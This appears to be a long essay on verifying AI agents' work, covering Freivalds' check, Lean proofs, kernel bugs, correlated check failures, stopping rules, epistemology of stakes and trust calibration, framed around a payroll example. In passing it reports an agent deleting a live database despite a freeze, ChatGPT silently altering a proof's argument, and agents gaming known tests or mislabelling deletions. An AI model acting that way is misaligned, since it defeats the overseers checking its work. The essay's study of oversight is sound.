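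A schedule for the pay run is its own witness. If no schedule exists, the agent can prove that too. Suppose the tax, pensions and bonus jobs all clash with one another. If tax runs on Monday, pensions must run on Tuesday, so bonuses must run on Monday, where they clash with tax. Mathematicians would draw the jobs as dots and the clashes as lines, and ask whether two colours are enough to give joined dots different colours. Any loop with an odd number of lines (an *odd cycle*), such as the one these three jobs form, shows that they are not, and every network that can't be two-coloured contains one. So a certifying algorithm can always supply a witness, whether or not a schedule exists.

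A conventional program that tests whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines answers only "yes" or "no", and a wrong "no" looks like a right one. Users of LEDA, a library of algorithms, worked with its version of this test for two years before anyone found a bug in it. Mehlhorn says in one talk that he and Stefan Näher adopted certifying algorithms, which give evidence with each answer so that a checker can verify it, as LEDA's design principle in 1995. In another talk, *Certifying Algorithms*, he points out that a developer could keep the program secret and publish only the checker. This would suit a company that buys an agent whose weights it can't inspect.

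For many practical yes-or-no questions, only one of the answers can be proved with a short piece of evidence. If the agent reports that some program still reads bank details from the old table, it can point to the line of code, but it has no equivalent evidence to show if it reports that no program does. The administrator can partly check the second report by removing access to the old table on her copy and seeing what breaks, but a program that runs once a year may not run during the test.

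*Proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, applies the same idea to software from strangers:

1. The person who will run the code publishes a safety policy, for example that it may read only its own part of the memory.
2. The supplier sends the code with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's computer works out from the code itself what has to be proved.
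4. It runs the code only if the attached proof proves exactly that.

If someone tampers with the code in transit, the proof either no longer matches the code or still shows that the altered code is safe. The recipient learns nothing about the supplier and doesn't need to. But the proof shows only that the code follows the policy, and code that accesses only its own memory can still calculate tax incorrectly.

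### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Sometimes a few coin tosses can replace the witness. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check the multiplication of two matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Someone supplies a table $C$ and says that it is the product of $A$ and $B$. The check has four steps:

1. Choose a vector $r$, a column of 0s and 1s, by tossing a coin for each entry.
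2. Multiply $B$ by $r$, and then $A$ by the result, to get $A(Br)$.
3. Multiply $C$ by $r$.
4. Accept if the two results are equal, and reject $C$ if they differ.

If $C$ is right, the results always agree. For an example of a wrong product, let

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&13\end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom right entry of $C$ should be 12. With two entries in $r$, there are four equally likely vectors:

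| $r$ | $A(Br)$ | $Cr$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Reject |

Half of the vectors expose the error here, and at least half do for tables of any size. If $C$ is wrong, then $D = AB - C$ has some entry $d$ that isn't zero, say in column $j$. Once the coins for every entry of $r$ except the $j$th have been tossed, the row of $D$ that contains $d$, multiplied by $r$, comes to some number $s$ if the last coin gives 0 and to $s+d$ if it gives 1. These can't both be zero, so at least one outcome of the last toss exposes the error.

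Each round therefore accepts a wrong product with probability at most one half. Twenty independent rounds all accept it with probability at most $(1/2)^{20}$, or 1 in 1,048,576. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while a round takes at most three million, so 20 rounds take at most 6% as many.

The one-half comes from the overseer's own coin tosses, not from a success rate over past products, so she doesn't have to ask which past products resemble this one. It holds equally whether the product came from a broken processor, a careless agent or an enemy who wants her to accept a false result. But the enemy must not know the coin tosses in advance. Someone who knew she would use only (1, 0) could give her the wrong product above without being caught.

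The one-in-a-million figure is the chance that a wrong product passes, not the chance that a product that has passed is wrong. Suppose a hostile producer supplies 999 wrong products for every right one. After 20 rounds, about one in 1,050 of the products that pass is wrong. Ten more rounds bring that below one in a million. The producer's record therefore still matters in principle, but the overseer can make up for a terrible one in seconds by running more rounds. If such a producer supplied the administrator's payroll changes, her test, which misses one fault in twenty, would leave her with mostly faulty changes.

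### A formal proof and its human readers

A *formal proof* spells out a mathematical argument down to the basic rules of logic, so that a computer can check every step. Until recently, people wrote most formal proofs by hand. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest packing of spheres, took 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic used AI to generate a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. The proof is in Lean, a programming language whose *kernel*, a comparatively small program, checks the steps, so people can know that the lines follow from one another without reading them.

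The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, announced in November 2026, has been certified by Lean and read by people. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), by the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), the company ran a non-public Anthropic model in its own research system, which reached a complete proof on the third day of the run.

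The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He gives two reasons for believing it anyway: it has a Lean certificate, and human experts have gone over it and understood it. Four of those experts have written an exposition for others.

His two reasons support each other because they could fail in different ways. Human readers can miss a gap in a long argument, and Aaronson mentions an attempted solution from 2019 that turned out to be wrong. Lean checks every step however long the proof is, but it can't check whether the theorem in the file is the conjecture people cared about. Four specialists in the field are well placed to judge that. They can also explain why the theorem is true, which other researchers need to understand if they want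 to use the ideas elsewhere.

Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) calls believing a result because Lean has verified it "basically an appeal to authority". That is right for someone who only hears that the check succeeded. But she defers to the people who built and ran the checker, not to the company that wants credit for the theorem. She could also run the check herself if she has the equipment. When Anthropic asked the mathematician who writes the blog Xena to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He was able to compile the code on a machine Anthropic lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

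### Errors in the checker

Lean's kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. The kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited one bug in the kernel and an unrelated one in nanoda. The developers of nanoda had already fixed theirs, but Kumar was using a week-old copy.

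Paulson (2026) argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that the episode is a reason to doubt that second checkers are worthwhile. He knows of no case in which one caught an error that a kernel had missed, and compares using one to towing a spare car everywhere, only to have it break down along with the first. De Moura, who created Lean, replies that the false proof needed two different bugs at once. In its release notes, Lean (2026) adds that nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, and urges users who may face malicious proofs to keep both programs up to date.

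Paulson describes the record fairly, but most of it comes from years when people made mistakes by accident. An AI system that can search for a flaw in one checker can also search for a flaw in two, though that search is harder. Since October, Lean has come with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction. The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. A compiler bug could still undermine the guarantee, so the developers translated con-leche into another programming language with a different compiler. An overseer always has to trust something, but here she trusts a few programs that many people use and attack, and she can apply the same programs to every proof she receives.

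### The statement and the question

A more common problem is that the computer has checked a proof of a different statement from the one intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short example. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. A version written in Lean for "natural numbers" can look right, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so that version is false.

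This slip is harmless because nobody can prove the false statement, but slips that make a statement easier to prove are worse. *FaithSieve* (2026) lists several ways in which a translation into Lean can go wrong, such as adding conditions, reversing an implication or weakening the conclusion. If a translator added the condition that $n$ is a multiple of 4, for example, the file would contain a correct proof of a result that Fermat could prove in the seventeenth century.

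In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Lean code accompanies 290 of the main theorems, but in about 38 of those cases (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive but weaker result. Xena points out that OpenAI never said the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily have assumed it did.

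An expert can easily compare the two statements when they are short, but some statements rest on many definitions. The formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully, and thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the system could prove the theorem from them. A wrong definition would often make the theorem false, so the proof does count as evidence, but it is weak evidence against errors that make the theorem easier to prove.

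AI reviewers have missed such errors too. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a library of formal statistics in which three false statements survived several rounds of review by the AI that wrote them. The AI couldn't finish the proofs and kept proposing more drastic ways to restructure them, until a person constructed counterexamples. The researchers recommend that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and again if the proof keeps failing. A tool called Comparator, which de Moura describes in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, helps with the first review. The overseer writes a file that contains the statements with the proofs left blank, and the AI system fills in the proofs. She then has to read only the file she wrote.

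A Lean proof may use a different argument from the written proof even when the theorem statements match. In an example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a user gave ChatGPT a flawed written proof and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT quietly fixed the mistake and returned a correct Lean proof. The Lean check was good evidence for the theorem but no evidence for the written proof, which was still wrong.

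Outside mathematics, the statement is a specification of what the output should do, and it can omit the purpose of the work. Suppose the administrator requires that every account number in the old table appear in the new one beside the same employee. A short script can compare all the rows, and if they match, the change meets the requirement no matter who wrote it. But the company wanted bank details in a separate table so that fewer people could see them, and the agent has given every user permission to read the new table. The change still passes the check because the requirement didn't cover access.

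### Tests, sources and experts

The row comparison is complete because the administrator can examine every row. A software test is usually incomplete because the program will later handle data nobody has seen yet. If she runs the old and new versions of the payroll program and compares every employee's pay, she has checked this month's pay run completely, but she has only sampled what the new version will do next year.

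Such a sample is weaker than a Freivalds round, which has at least an even chance of catching any wrong product. A test catches a faulty program only if it uses an input on which the program fails. Suppose a program miscalculates pay only for employees who changed departments while on unpaid leave, and they make up one in 10,000 employees. A test on 500 randomly chosen employees will miss the fault 95% of the time. Anthropic's automated tests likewise missed the Claude Code bug that appeared only after an idle hour.

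Tests are also weaker when the producer knows them, because an agent that can read the tests can write code that handles those cases and little else. A company can prevent this by keeping some tests out of the agent's reach or by generating them after the code is finished, just as Freivalds' coin tosses have to come after the product. Code can also pass every test and still be unacceptable, for example because it duplicates half of another program or because nobody on the staff understands it well enough to maintain it.

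Checking a source has a different limit. When the agent cites the database manual, the administrator can fully confirm that the page exists and supports the agent's sentence, but this doesn't show that the manual is right. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own research areas. It flagged a mistake in five of them, including one of his own from 2023, and he confirmed that all five mistakes were real. His experiment shows that the flags were worth following up, but not how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

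Those papers had been published with their mistakes still in them. Expert review is still the best check on much professional work, because an expert can notice that a requirement is missing and no script can. How well reviewers perform depends on the conditions they work under and has to be measured by experiment. Three of the papers that OpenAI released without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, the sort of mistake that Lean's kernel would have caught.

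### When the answer key is wrong

Every check compares an output with a standard, and the standard can be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. Each would typically take a world expert about a day or less, and requires a numerical answer that nobody could guess, so that a program can compare it with the specialist's own.

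GPT-6 Astra, working with web access, at first seemed to get several of the problems wrong. When the researchers took these back to the experts who had set them, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and after they corrected these, Astra's answer was right in each case. Its final score was 49 out of 50, at an average cost of under $3 a problem. No agent solved the remaining problem, which asks for the equation behind a given curve and involves some play on the terms of the question.

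This will happen more often as systems improve. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent is right on 98% of problems and the answer key on 94%, and that their errors are independent and they never give the same wrong answer. They will disagree on about 8% of the problems, and the agent will be right in three quarters of those cases. An overseer who marked every disagreement as the agent's error would usually be wrong. She should instead go through both solutions when they disagree, as the physicists did.

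The physicists found their errors by following up disagreements. If an expert and Astra had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have checked them. An automated analysis also found two questions that left a convention open, so more than one answer was defensible, and Chandra and colleagues had to widen the answer key. Experts had written the problems to have exactly one answer, so this is another example of the gap between specification and intention.

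Other test sets have had similar faults. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who re-graded leading physics tests found broken evaluations. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), which examines collections of Lean problems, has a category for problems that are ambiguous, ill-posed or false as stated. Such errors also affect system-level certification, since a company that chooses an agent by its score relies on the answer key.

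### Forecasts, taste and slow effects

Some outputs can't be checked in time, or at all. Suppose the agent forecasts a 70% chance that overtime costs will rise next year. The administrator has to set the budget before the outcome is known, and even afterwards one outcome won't show whether 70% was right. She can still check whether the overtime figures match the payroll, whether the agent counted a one-off strike as a trend, and whether the chances it gives for the separate departments are consistent with the total. She can also compare the agent's earlier forecasts with what happened, but then she is relying on a track record again and has to decide which past cases are similar.

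Judgements of taste may never be settled by a later fact. Chandra and colleagues say that physicists largely share a sense of which problems are interesting, though they are far from a consensus, and that agents don't seem to have the same "taste". When asked for new problems, agents dwelt on details that a person might find dull. The researchers base this on experience and conversations, and acknowledge that others may disagree. An overseer who asks for research topics, or for the wording of a letter about late pay, can check that a topic is new or that the letter gives the right date. She can also show two versions of the letter to a few employees to find out how they will take it. Beyond that she has to judge for herself, because a second opinion from a machine would show only that machine's preference.

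Actions with slow effects are the most troublesome because they can look successful for months. If the agent proposes keeping payroll backups for 30 days instead of a year, every pay run will go as well as before. The harm appears only when an auditor asks for a file from last spring. The administrator can't test for that when she reviews the proposal, but she can check the retention rules that apply to the company and have the older backups moved to cheap storage instead of deleted. She can then test right away whether the company can restore last spring's file from there.

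## How much evidence is enough to act on the output?

Few of the checks available to an overseer catch every fault, so a change that has passed one may still be faulty. How much risk she can accept depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much effort further checking would take.

### Combining the results of checks

Suppose the administrator can't tell from the log which table description the agent read, so she starts from the 21% error rate for structural changes in the company's trial. She also has an automated test suite that is less thorough than her comparison of two payrolls. The suite catches 80% of faulty changes and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones. Under Bayes' rule, a pass or a fail multiplies the odds that the change is sound by that result's likelihood ratio.

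The odds that the change is sound start at 79 to 21, or about 3.8 to 1. A sound change passes the check 95% of the time and a faulty one 20% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. A pass therefore raises the odds to 17.9 to 1, which is a 5.3% risk of a fault. If the change also passes a second, independent check of the same quality, the odds rise to 85 to 1 and the risk falls to 1.2%.

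"Independent" here means that the second check catches 80% of the faults the first one missed. If it has all the same blind spots, as when she reruns the suite, it will pass whatever the first one passed, so the risk stays at 5.3%.

The starting figure matters just as much. If she had started from the agent's overall error rate of 3% instead of 21%, one passed test would have lowered the risk to 0.65% instead of 5.3%. A failed test would have raised it to only 33% instead of 81%, so she might have mistakenly dismissed the failure as a probable false alarm.

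### Checks that fail together

Two checks can miss the same faults even if different people built them, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies a 1985 model of this effect to AI-written software. Let $b$ be the probability that the agent makes a fault on a given task, and $t$ the probability that a check misses it. Averaged over tasks, the probability that a fault gets through is

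$$P(\text{escape}) = E[b]\,E[t] + \text{Cov}(b,t).$$

If the agent tends to go wrong on the same tasks where the check tends to miss faults, the covariance between the two rates is positive. Multiplying their averages then underestimates how often a fault occurs and goes undetected.

The same arithmetic applies to two checks. Suppose half of all faults are easy and half are hard, and each check catches every easy fault but misses 40% of the hard ones. Each check still misses 20% of faults on average. Together they miss 16% of the hard faults, which is 8% of all faults, twice the 4% expected if their misses were independent. The risk that an output is faulty after passing both checks is then 2.3% instead of 1.2%.

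Ghanem proposes measuring the problem by dividing a check's miss rate on the agent's own faults by its miss rate on faults from other sources. If the test suite misses 40% of the agent's faults but 20% of the faults that programmers plant, the ratio is 2, and an output that passes has a 10% risk of being faulty rather than 5.3%.

The best direct evidence comes from *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), which repeated an experiment from the 1980s. The researchers had coding agents write the same missile-defence program many times, using 23 models and three programming languages, then ran the 48 programs that passed a screening test on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake, using the circle through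 three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

A majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but one very bad program accounted for more than half of the 387. The trios that failed at all did so on about 416 inputs on average, close to the maximum of 419. Voting corrected an error when only one program made it, but not when two programs made the same mistake. In a broader test, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed.

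Reviews by AI models also overlap in the errors they catch. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by another company's model raised the figure to 56.7%. This mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's best model, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Even 56.7% is far below the 96% that two independent checks would find if each caught 80% of errors.

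A second check is most useful if it works differently from the first. After an automated test suite, the administrator would probably learn more by comparing every row of the two tables than by having another model write more tests. Ghanem adds that rule-based tools don't share a language model's assumptions, although they find only the kinds of fault they were designed for.

### When another check stops paying

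Suppose each check takes 2 hours of work, and a faulty change costs 200 hours to put right. If the risk is $p$ and the administrator would otherwise accept the change, a further check saves $0.8 \times 200 \times p$ hours on average. It pays when

$$p > \frac{2}{0.8 \times 200} = 1.25\%.$$

At the initial risk of 21%, the first check saves about 34 hours on average, and the second saves 8.5. A third would save only 1.9 hours, which is less than the check takes, so the overseer stops after two. She doesn't need to consider later checks, because each check the output passes makes the next one less valuable.

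This calculation ignores false alarms. If each takes four hours to clear up, the threshold rises to about 1.4%, and she still stops after two checks. Even after she stops checking, she should reject the change if it would save the company less than 2.3 hours, which is the average loss from a 1.2% risk of losing 200 hours.

Now suppose the agent also proposes deleting the old table and all its backups. If some program still needs the table, staff will have to collect bank details from every employee again, which would take 2,000 hours. The threshold falls to 0.125%. A third pass would leave a risk of 0.25%, which is still above the threshold, and a fourth would leave 0.05%, so she should run four independent checks.

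Few companies have four independent checks, and making the action reversible usually takes less work. If a copy of the table reduces the possible loss to 200 hours, it saves 21 hours on average at a risk of 1.2%. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database even though its user had declared a freeze on changes. A snapshot made it possible to recover the data.

### How much the guesses matter

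The inputs to this calculation are partly guesses. The table shows what happens when one of them changes and the rest stay the same.

| Changed input | Threshold for another check | Checks before stopping | Calculated risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 2 | 1.2% |
| Starting risk of 6% | 1.25% | 2 | 0.3% |
| Starting risk of 3% | 1.25% | 1 | 0.65% |
| Checks catch 76% of faults | 1.3% | 3 | 0.4% |
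| Checks catch 60% of faults | 1.7% | 4 | 0.8% |
| Each check takes 10 hours | 6.25% | 1 | 5.3% |
| A fault costs 2,000 hours | 0.125% | 4 | 0.05% |

A catch rate of 76% is realistic. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) reports that a system of four AI checkers caught 76.1% of the bugs in a set of 99 code samples. Lowering the assumed rate from 80% to 76% makes a third check worthwhile, but only slightly. The check would take 2 hours and save 2.5, so an administrator who skipped it would lose half an hour on average.

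Mistakes about the starting risk or independence lose much more time. Someone who starts from 3% when the true figure is 21% will stop after one pass, with a true risk of 5.3%, and skip a 2-hour check that would have saved 8.5 hours. Someone who counts a rerun of the same suite as an independent check is left with the same 5.3% risk. If the loss would be 2,000 hours, the check she skips would have saved 85 hours.

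Companies can replace some of the guesses with measurements. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), a person directing AI developers recreated known failures and confirmed that the tests detected them. A check that produces no result should never count as a pass. The case study describes an audit that had stopped running without anyone receiving an error, and a report that left missing checks out of its pass rate.

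A small trial gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If the administrator plants 20 faults and the suite catches 16, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%, and the rule could require from two to four checks. The estimate of the starting error rate can also be too low if an AI judge marked the trial. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts errors that it also makes.

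### Do the stakes change what she knows?

Suppose that, after two passes, the administrator's risk of error is 1.2% both for the reversible change and for her belief that no program still needs the old table. She should accept the change but keep checking before she deletes the table. Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes affect only what she should do or also what she knows. According to *purism*, knowledge depends only on factors connected with truth, such as evidence and reliability. According to *pragmatic encroachment*, it also depends on practical stakes.

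In *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, Fantl and McGrath (2002) illustrate the second view with two train passengers. One is on a relaxed trip to Providence and hears from a stranger that the train stops in Foxboro. He seems to know that it does. The other overhears a similar remark, but her career depends on reaching Foxboro. It seems that she doesn't know and should check, although she has the same evidence. Stanley also defends the view that whether a person knows something depends partly on what is at stake for them, in *Knowledge and Practical Interests*.

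Fantl and McGrath concede that such reactions don't refute purism. Their stronger argument, in *On Pragmatic Encroachment in Epistemology*, connects knowledge with action. Applied to the deletion, it goes like this:

1. Suppose the administrator knows that no program needs the old table.
2. She also knows that, if no program needs it, deleting it now is best, since another check would waste two hours.
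3. So she knows that deleting it now is best, and it is rational for her to do so.
4. But it isn't rational, because a 2-hour check would save 19 hours on average.
5. So she doesn't know that no program needs the table.

If the loss were only 200 hours, the fourth step would fail, and the same evidence could amount to knowledge. The argument works only if people can know things without being certain of them. If they couldn't, they would know very little, which is why Fantl and McGrath (2019), in *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*, say they accept pragmatic encroachment "reluctantly".

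Purists reply that stakes aren't evidence. If a colleague stores a copy of the old table at ten o'clock, the possible loss falls, but the chance that a program needs the table stays the same. It is odd to say that the administrator now knows something she didn't know at nine. Fantl and McGrath admit that their view has consequences like this. For example, it implies that a traveller regains knowledge about a train when someone cancels her interview.

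Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, gives purists a better argument by rejecting the link between knowledge and action. She imagines someone who checks a train timetable online, unaware that a hacker has replaced it with last season's. Both timetables list the train at the same time. The traveller's belief is true by luck, so it isn't knowledge, but she was right to rely on it. Action can also require more than knowledge. Two people may both know when a film starts, though one has phoned the cinema and has better grounds. On this view, the administrator can know that no program needs the table and still have good reason to run another check.

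Studies of how people use the word "know" haven't settled whether knowledge depends on the stakes. Rose, Machery and colleagues, in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, gave 4,504 people in 15 countries cases with high and low stakes and found that the stakes didn't affect whether they ascribed knowledge. According to Kanovsky, Kim and colleagues, in *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, experiments that hold the evidence fixed rarely find an effect, but experiments that ask how much evidence someone needs consistently do. Shurakov (2025), in *The Stakes Effect*, found that people withdrew claims to knowledge more often when the stakes rose. Nagel, in *Knowledge Ascriptions and the Psychological Consequences of Changing Stakes*, proposes that stakes affect how readily people settle on a belief, which purists can accept while denying that knowledge itself depends on the stakes.

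Both views lead the administrator to run the same checks, so the dispute matters more for what she records. If she approves the reversible change and writes "verified: nothing uses the old table", another team may rely on that note next month to delete the table. On one view, "verified" is wrong for the other team, which doesn't know that nothing uses the table. On the other, the note is true but isn't enough to justify the deletion. She should instead record which checks she ran and the risk that remains, so that the other team can weigh that risk against the harm a mistake would do. Purism is also the safer habit for an overseer, because it keeps the stakes from affecting her estimate of the risk. She may accept a higher risk because payday is approaching, but she should never lower her estimate for that reason.

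### The cut-off inside a check

A related argument concerns *inductive risk*, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In 1953, Richard Rudner argued that how sure scientists must be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be, so they can't avoid value judgements. Fantl and McGrath point out that a purist can agree, if the value judgement is about what it is responsible to accept and not about how strong the evidence is.

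Many tools report only "pass" or "fail", which limits a natural reply to Rudner, that experts should report probabilities and let the people who bear the consequences decide. Whoever set the test suite's cut-off has already weighed missed faults against false alarms, perhaps without knowing how much either would harm this company. A stricter setting might catch 90% of faulty changes but fail 20% of sound ones. A change that passed would then have a 3.2% chance of being faulty instead of 5.3%, but four times as many sound changes would fail. That setting might suit deletions but not routine corrections. Schmidt and Blatt argue that people who assess an AI system should set a higher standard of reliability where the moral stakes are higher, and may need separate limits for false positives and false negatives.

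### Rules set in advance

An overseer can't do this arithmetic for each of 200 changes a month, especially the night before payday, but the company can do it once for each type of action. Ghanem proposes sorting actions by how much harm an error would do, whether people can undo it, how quickly someone must decide, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the inputs. An accountable person then defines an "action envelope", a set of reversible and limited actions that the system may take without approval. People review a sample of these actions afterwards.

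Ghanem leaves the thresholds to each organisation and reports no experiment on whether the framework works. The stopping rule can supply some of the thresholds. For the payroll company, the rules might be:

| Type of action | Starting risk | Cost of an error | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine correction, easy to undo | 1% | 20 hours | Accept it and review a sample later |
| Structural change, old table kept | 21% | 200 hours | Run two independent checks |
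| Deletion of data | 21% | 2,000 hours | Store a copy first, or run four independent checks |
| Change to who can see bank details | Unknown | Hard to estimate | A specialist forms a view before reading the agent's summary, then decides |
| Change to these rules | Unknown | Hard to estimate | The person accountable for the payroll decides |

A 2-hour check of a routine correction would save about ten minutes on average, so requiring one would take time away from checking riskier changes.

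The rules work only if someone assigns each action to the right type. The company shouldn't leave that to the agent, which might describe a deletion as tidying up. A short script can look for commands that delete data or change permissions. The administrator also needs to set a rule aside when she learns something that makes its starting figure wrong. If she finds that the agent read the outdated table description, the risk starts at 80%, and even three independent passes would leave it at 3.6%. She should have the agent redo the work with the current description before she runs any tests.

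## Does human trust follow the quality of each output?

Rules can send the riskier types of action to the administrator for review, but she still decides how closely to read each change. Her reading protects the payroll only if she doubts faulty changes more than sound ones. Long before language models existed, researchers were studying whether people do this, mostly with autopilots, alarms and other automation.

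### Four ways for trust to match a system

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, name four respects in which trust can fit a system well or badly:

- *Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do.
- *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Someone with poor resolution trusts a system that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 99% of the time.
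- *Functional specificity* is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions instead of the whole system.
- *Temporal specificity* is the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability.

An overseer's average trust can match an AI's success rate even when that trust is too high or too low for every individual output. In the company's trial, the agent got 79 of 100 structural changes right, but its success depended heavily on which description of the tables it had read. The accompanying table adds three invented overseers whose trust in these changes averages 79%.

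| Description the agent read | Changes | Share right | Steady overseer's trust | Observant overseer's trust | Contrary overseer's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80 | 94% | 79% | 94% | 75% |
| Outdated | 20 | 20% | 79% | 20% | 95% |
| All | 100 | 79% | 79% | 79% | 79% |

Only the observant overseer's trust changes with the conditions of each run. The steady overseer trusts 80 changes too little and 20 far too much. The contrary overseer is even further off, perhaps because the agent writes neater code when it works from the simpler, older description. All three would look well calibrated to anyone who compared only the bottom row.

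Lee and See give an example of trust that didn't change when it should have. The navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The crew may have had good reason to trust the system on most days. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake when they rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

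### How trust moves after a success or a failure

People often learn how good a system is from its past results. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured how 75 people adjusted their trust in an automated aid after each result. Participants looked at 150 pictures and then worked through 40 pairs, each with one picture they had seen and one new one. For each pair, they picked the one they thought they had seen, saw the aid's recommendation and chose again. They then learned whether their final choice was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

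On average, right advice raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points, and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. One wrong recommendation undid about three right ones, so trust would stay level if the aid were right roughly three times in four. After the last pair, average trust was 57 in the 70% group, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group. In a separate experiment, Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues also found that people adjusted their trust to a system's accuracy, and suggested that trust rises when accuracy is above 70% and falls when it is below.

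After a few dozen cases with feedback, people can tell a better system from a worse one, but it is harder for them to tell good advice from bad. In this experiment, trust fell after participants had already followed or resisted a wrong recommendation, so the lower trust applied to the next recommendation, which was probably right. To catch wrong advice in time, participants had only their own memory to rely on, and it worked unevenly. Of the 75 people, 63 kept a right answer at least once despite wrong advice, and 63 gave one up at least once.

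Their trust also depended on the outcome. When wrong advice led people to abandon a right answer, trust fell by 5.0 points, but when they kept the right answer, it fell by only 3.7, even though the advice was equally wrong. Likewise, an administrator may lose less trust in an agent after catching its faulty change in review than after a faulty change ruins a pay run, though the two faults are equally good evidence about the agent.

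Trust can also lag behind a system that is improving. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people identify the dominant colour in a display over 300 trials, with advice from an aid whose reliability changed. Trust started high and declined when reliability fell from 100% to 50%, but it also declined when reliability rose from 50% to 100%. Trust rose only in a third group, whose aid improved from 70% to 100%.

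If each success and failure always moved trust by the amounts Yang and colleagues measured, trust should have begun to recover once the aid was right more than three-quarters of the time. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that recovery is difficult after people have used an unreliable system, so early failures may have a lasting effect. An administrator who used a faulty agent before its developer repaired it may keep rejecting its good changes, while a colleague who started after the repair accepts them.

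People also differ in how their trust responds to experience. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) sorted people into types by how their trust changed, and predicted a person's type with 70% accuracy.

People's stated trust in an AI only partly predicts how they act. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies, only one of which deliberately introduced AI errors and measured how people behaved afterwards. In that study, reliance fell less than trust ratings did. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar finding from 1994, that information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. A company that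 surveys its reviewers' trust in an agent may therefore learn little about which changes they approve.

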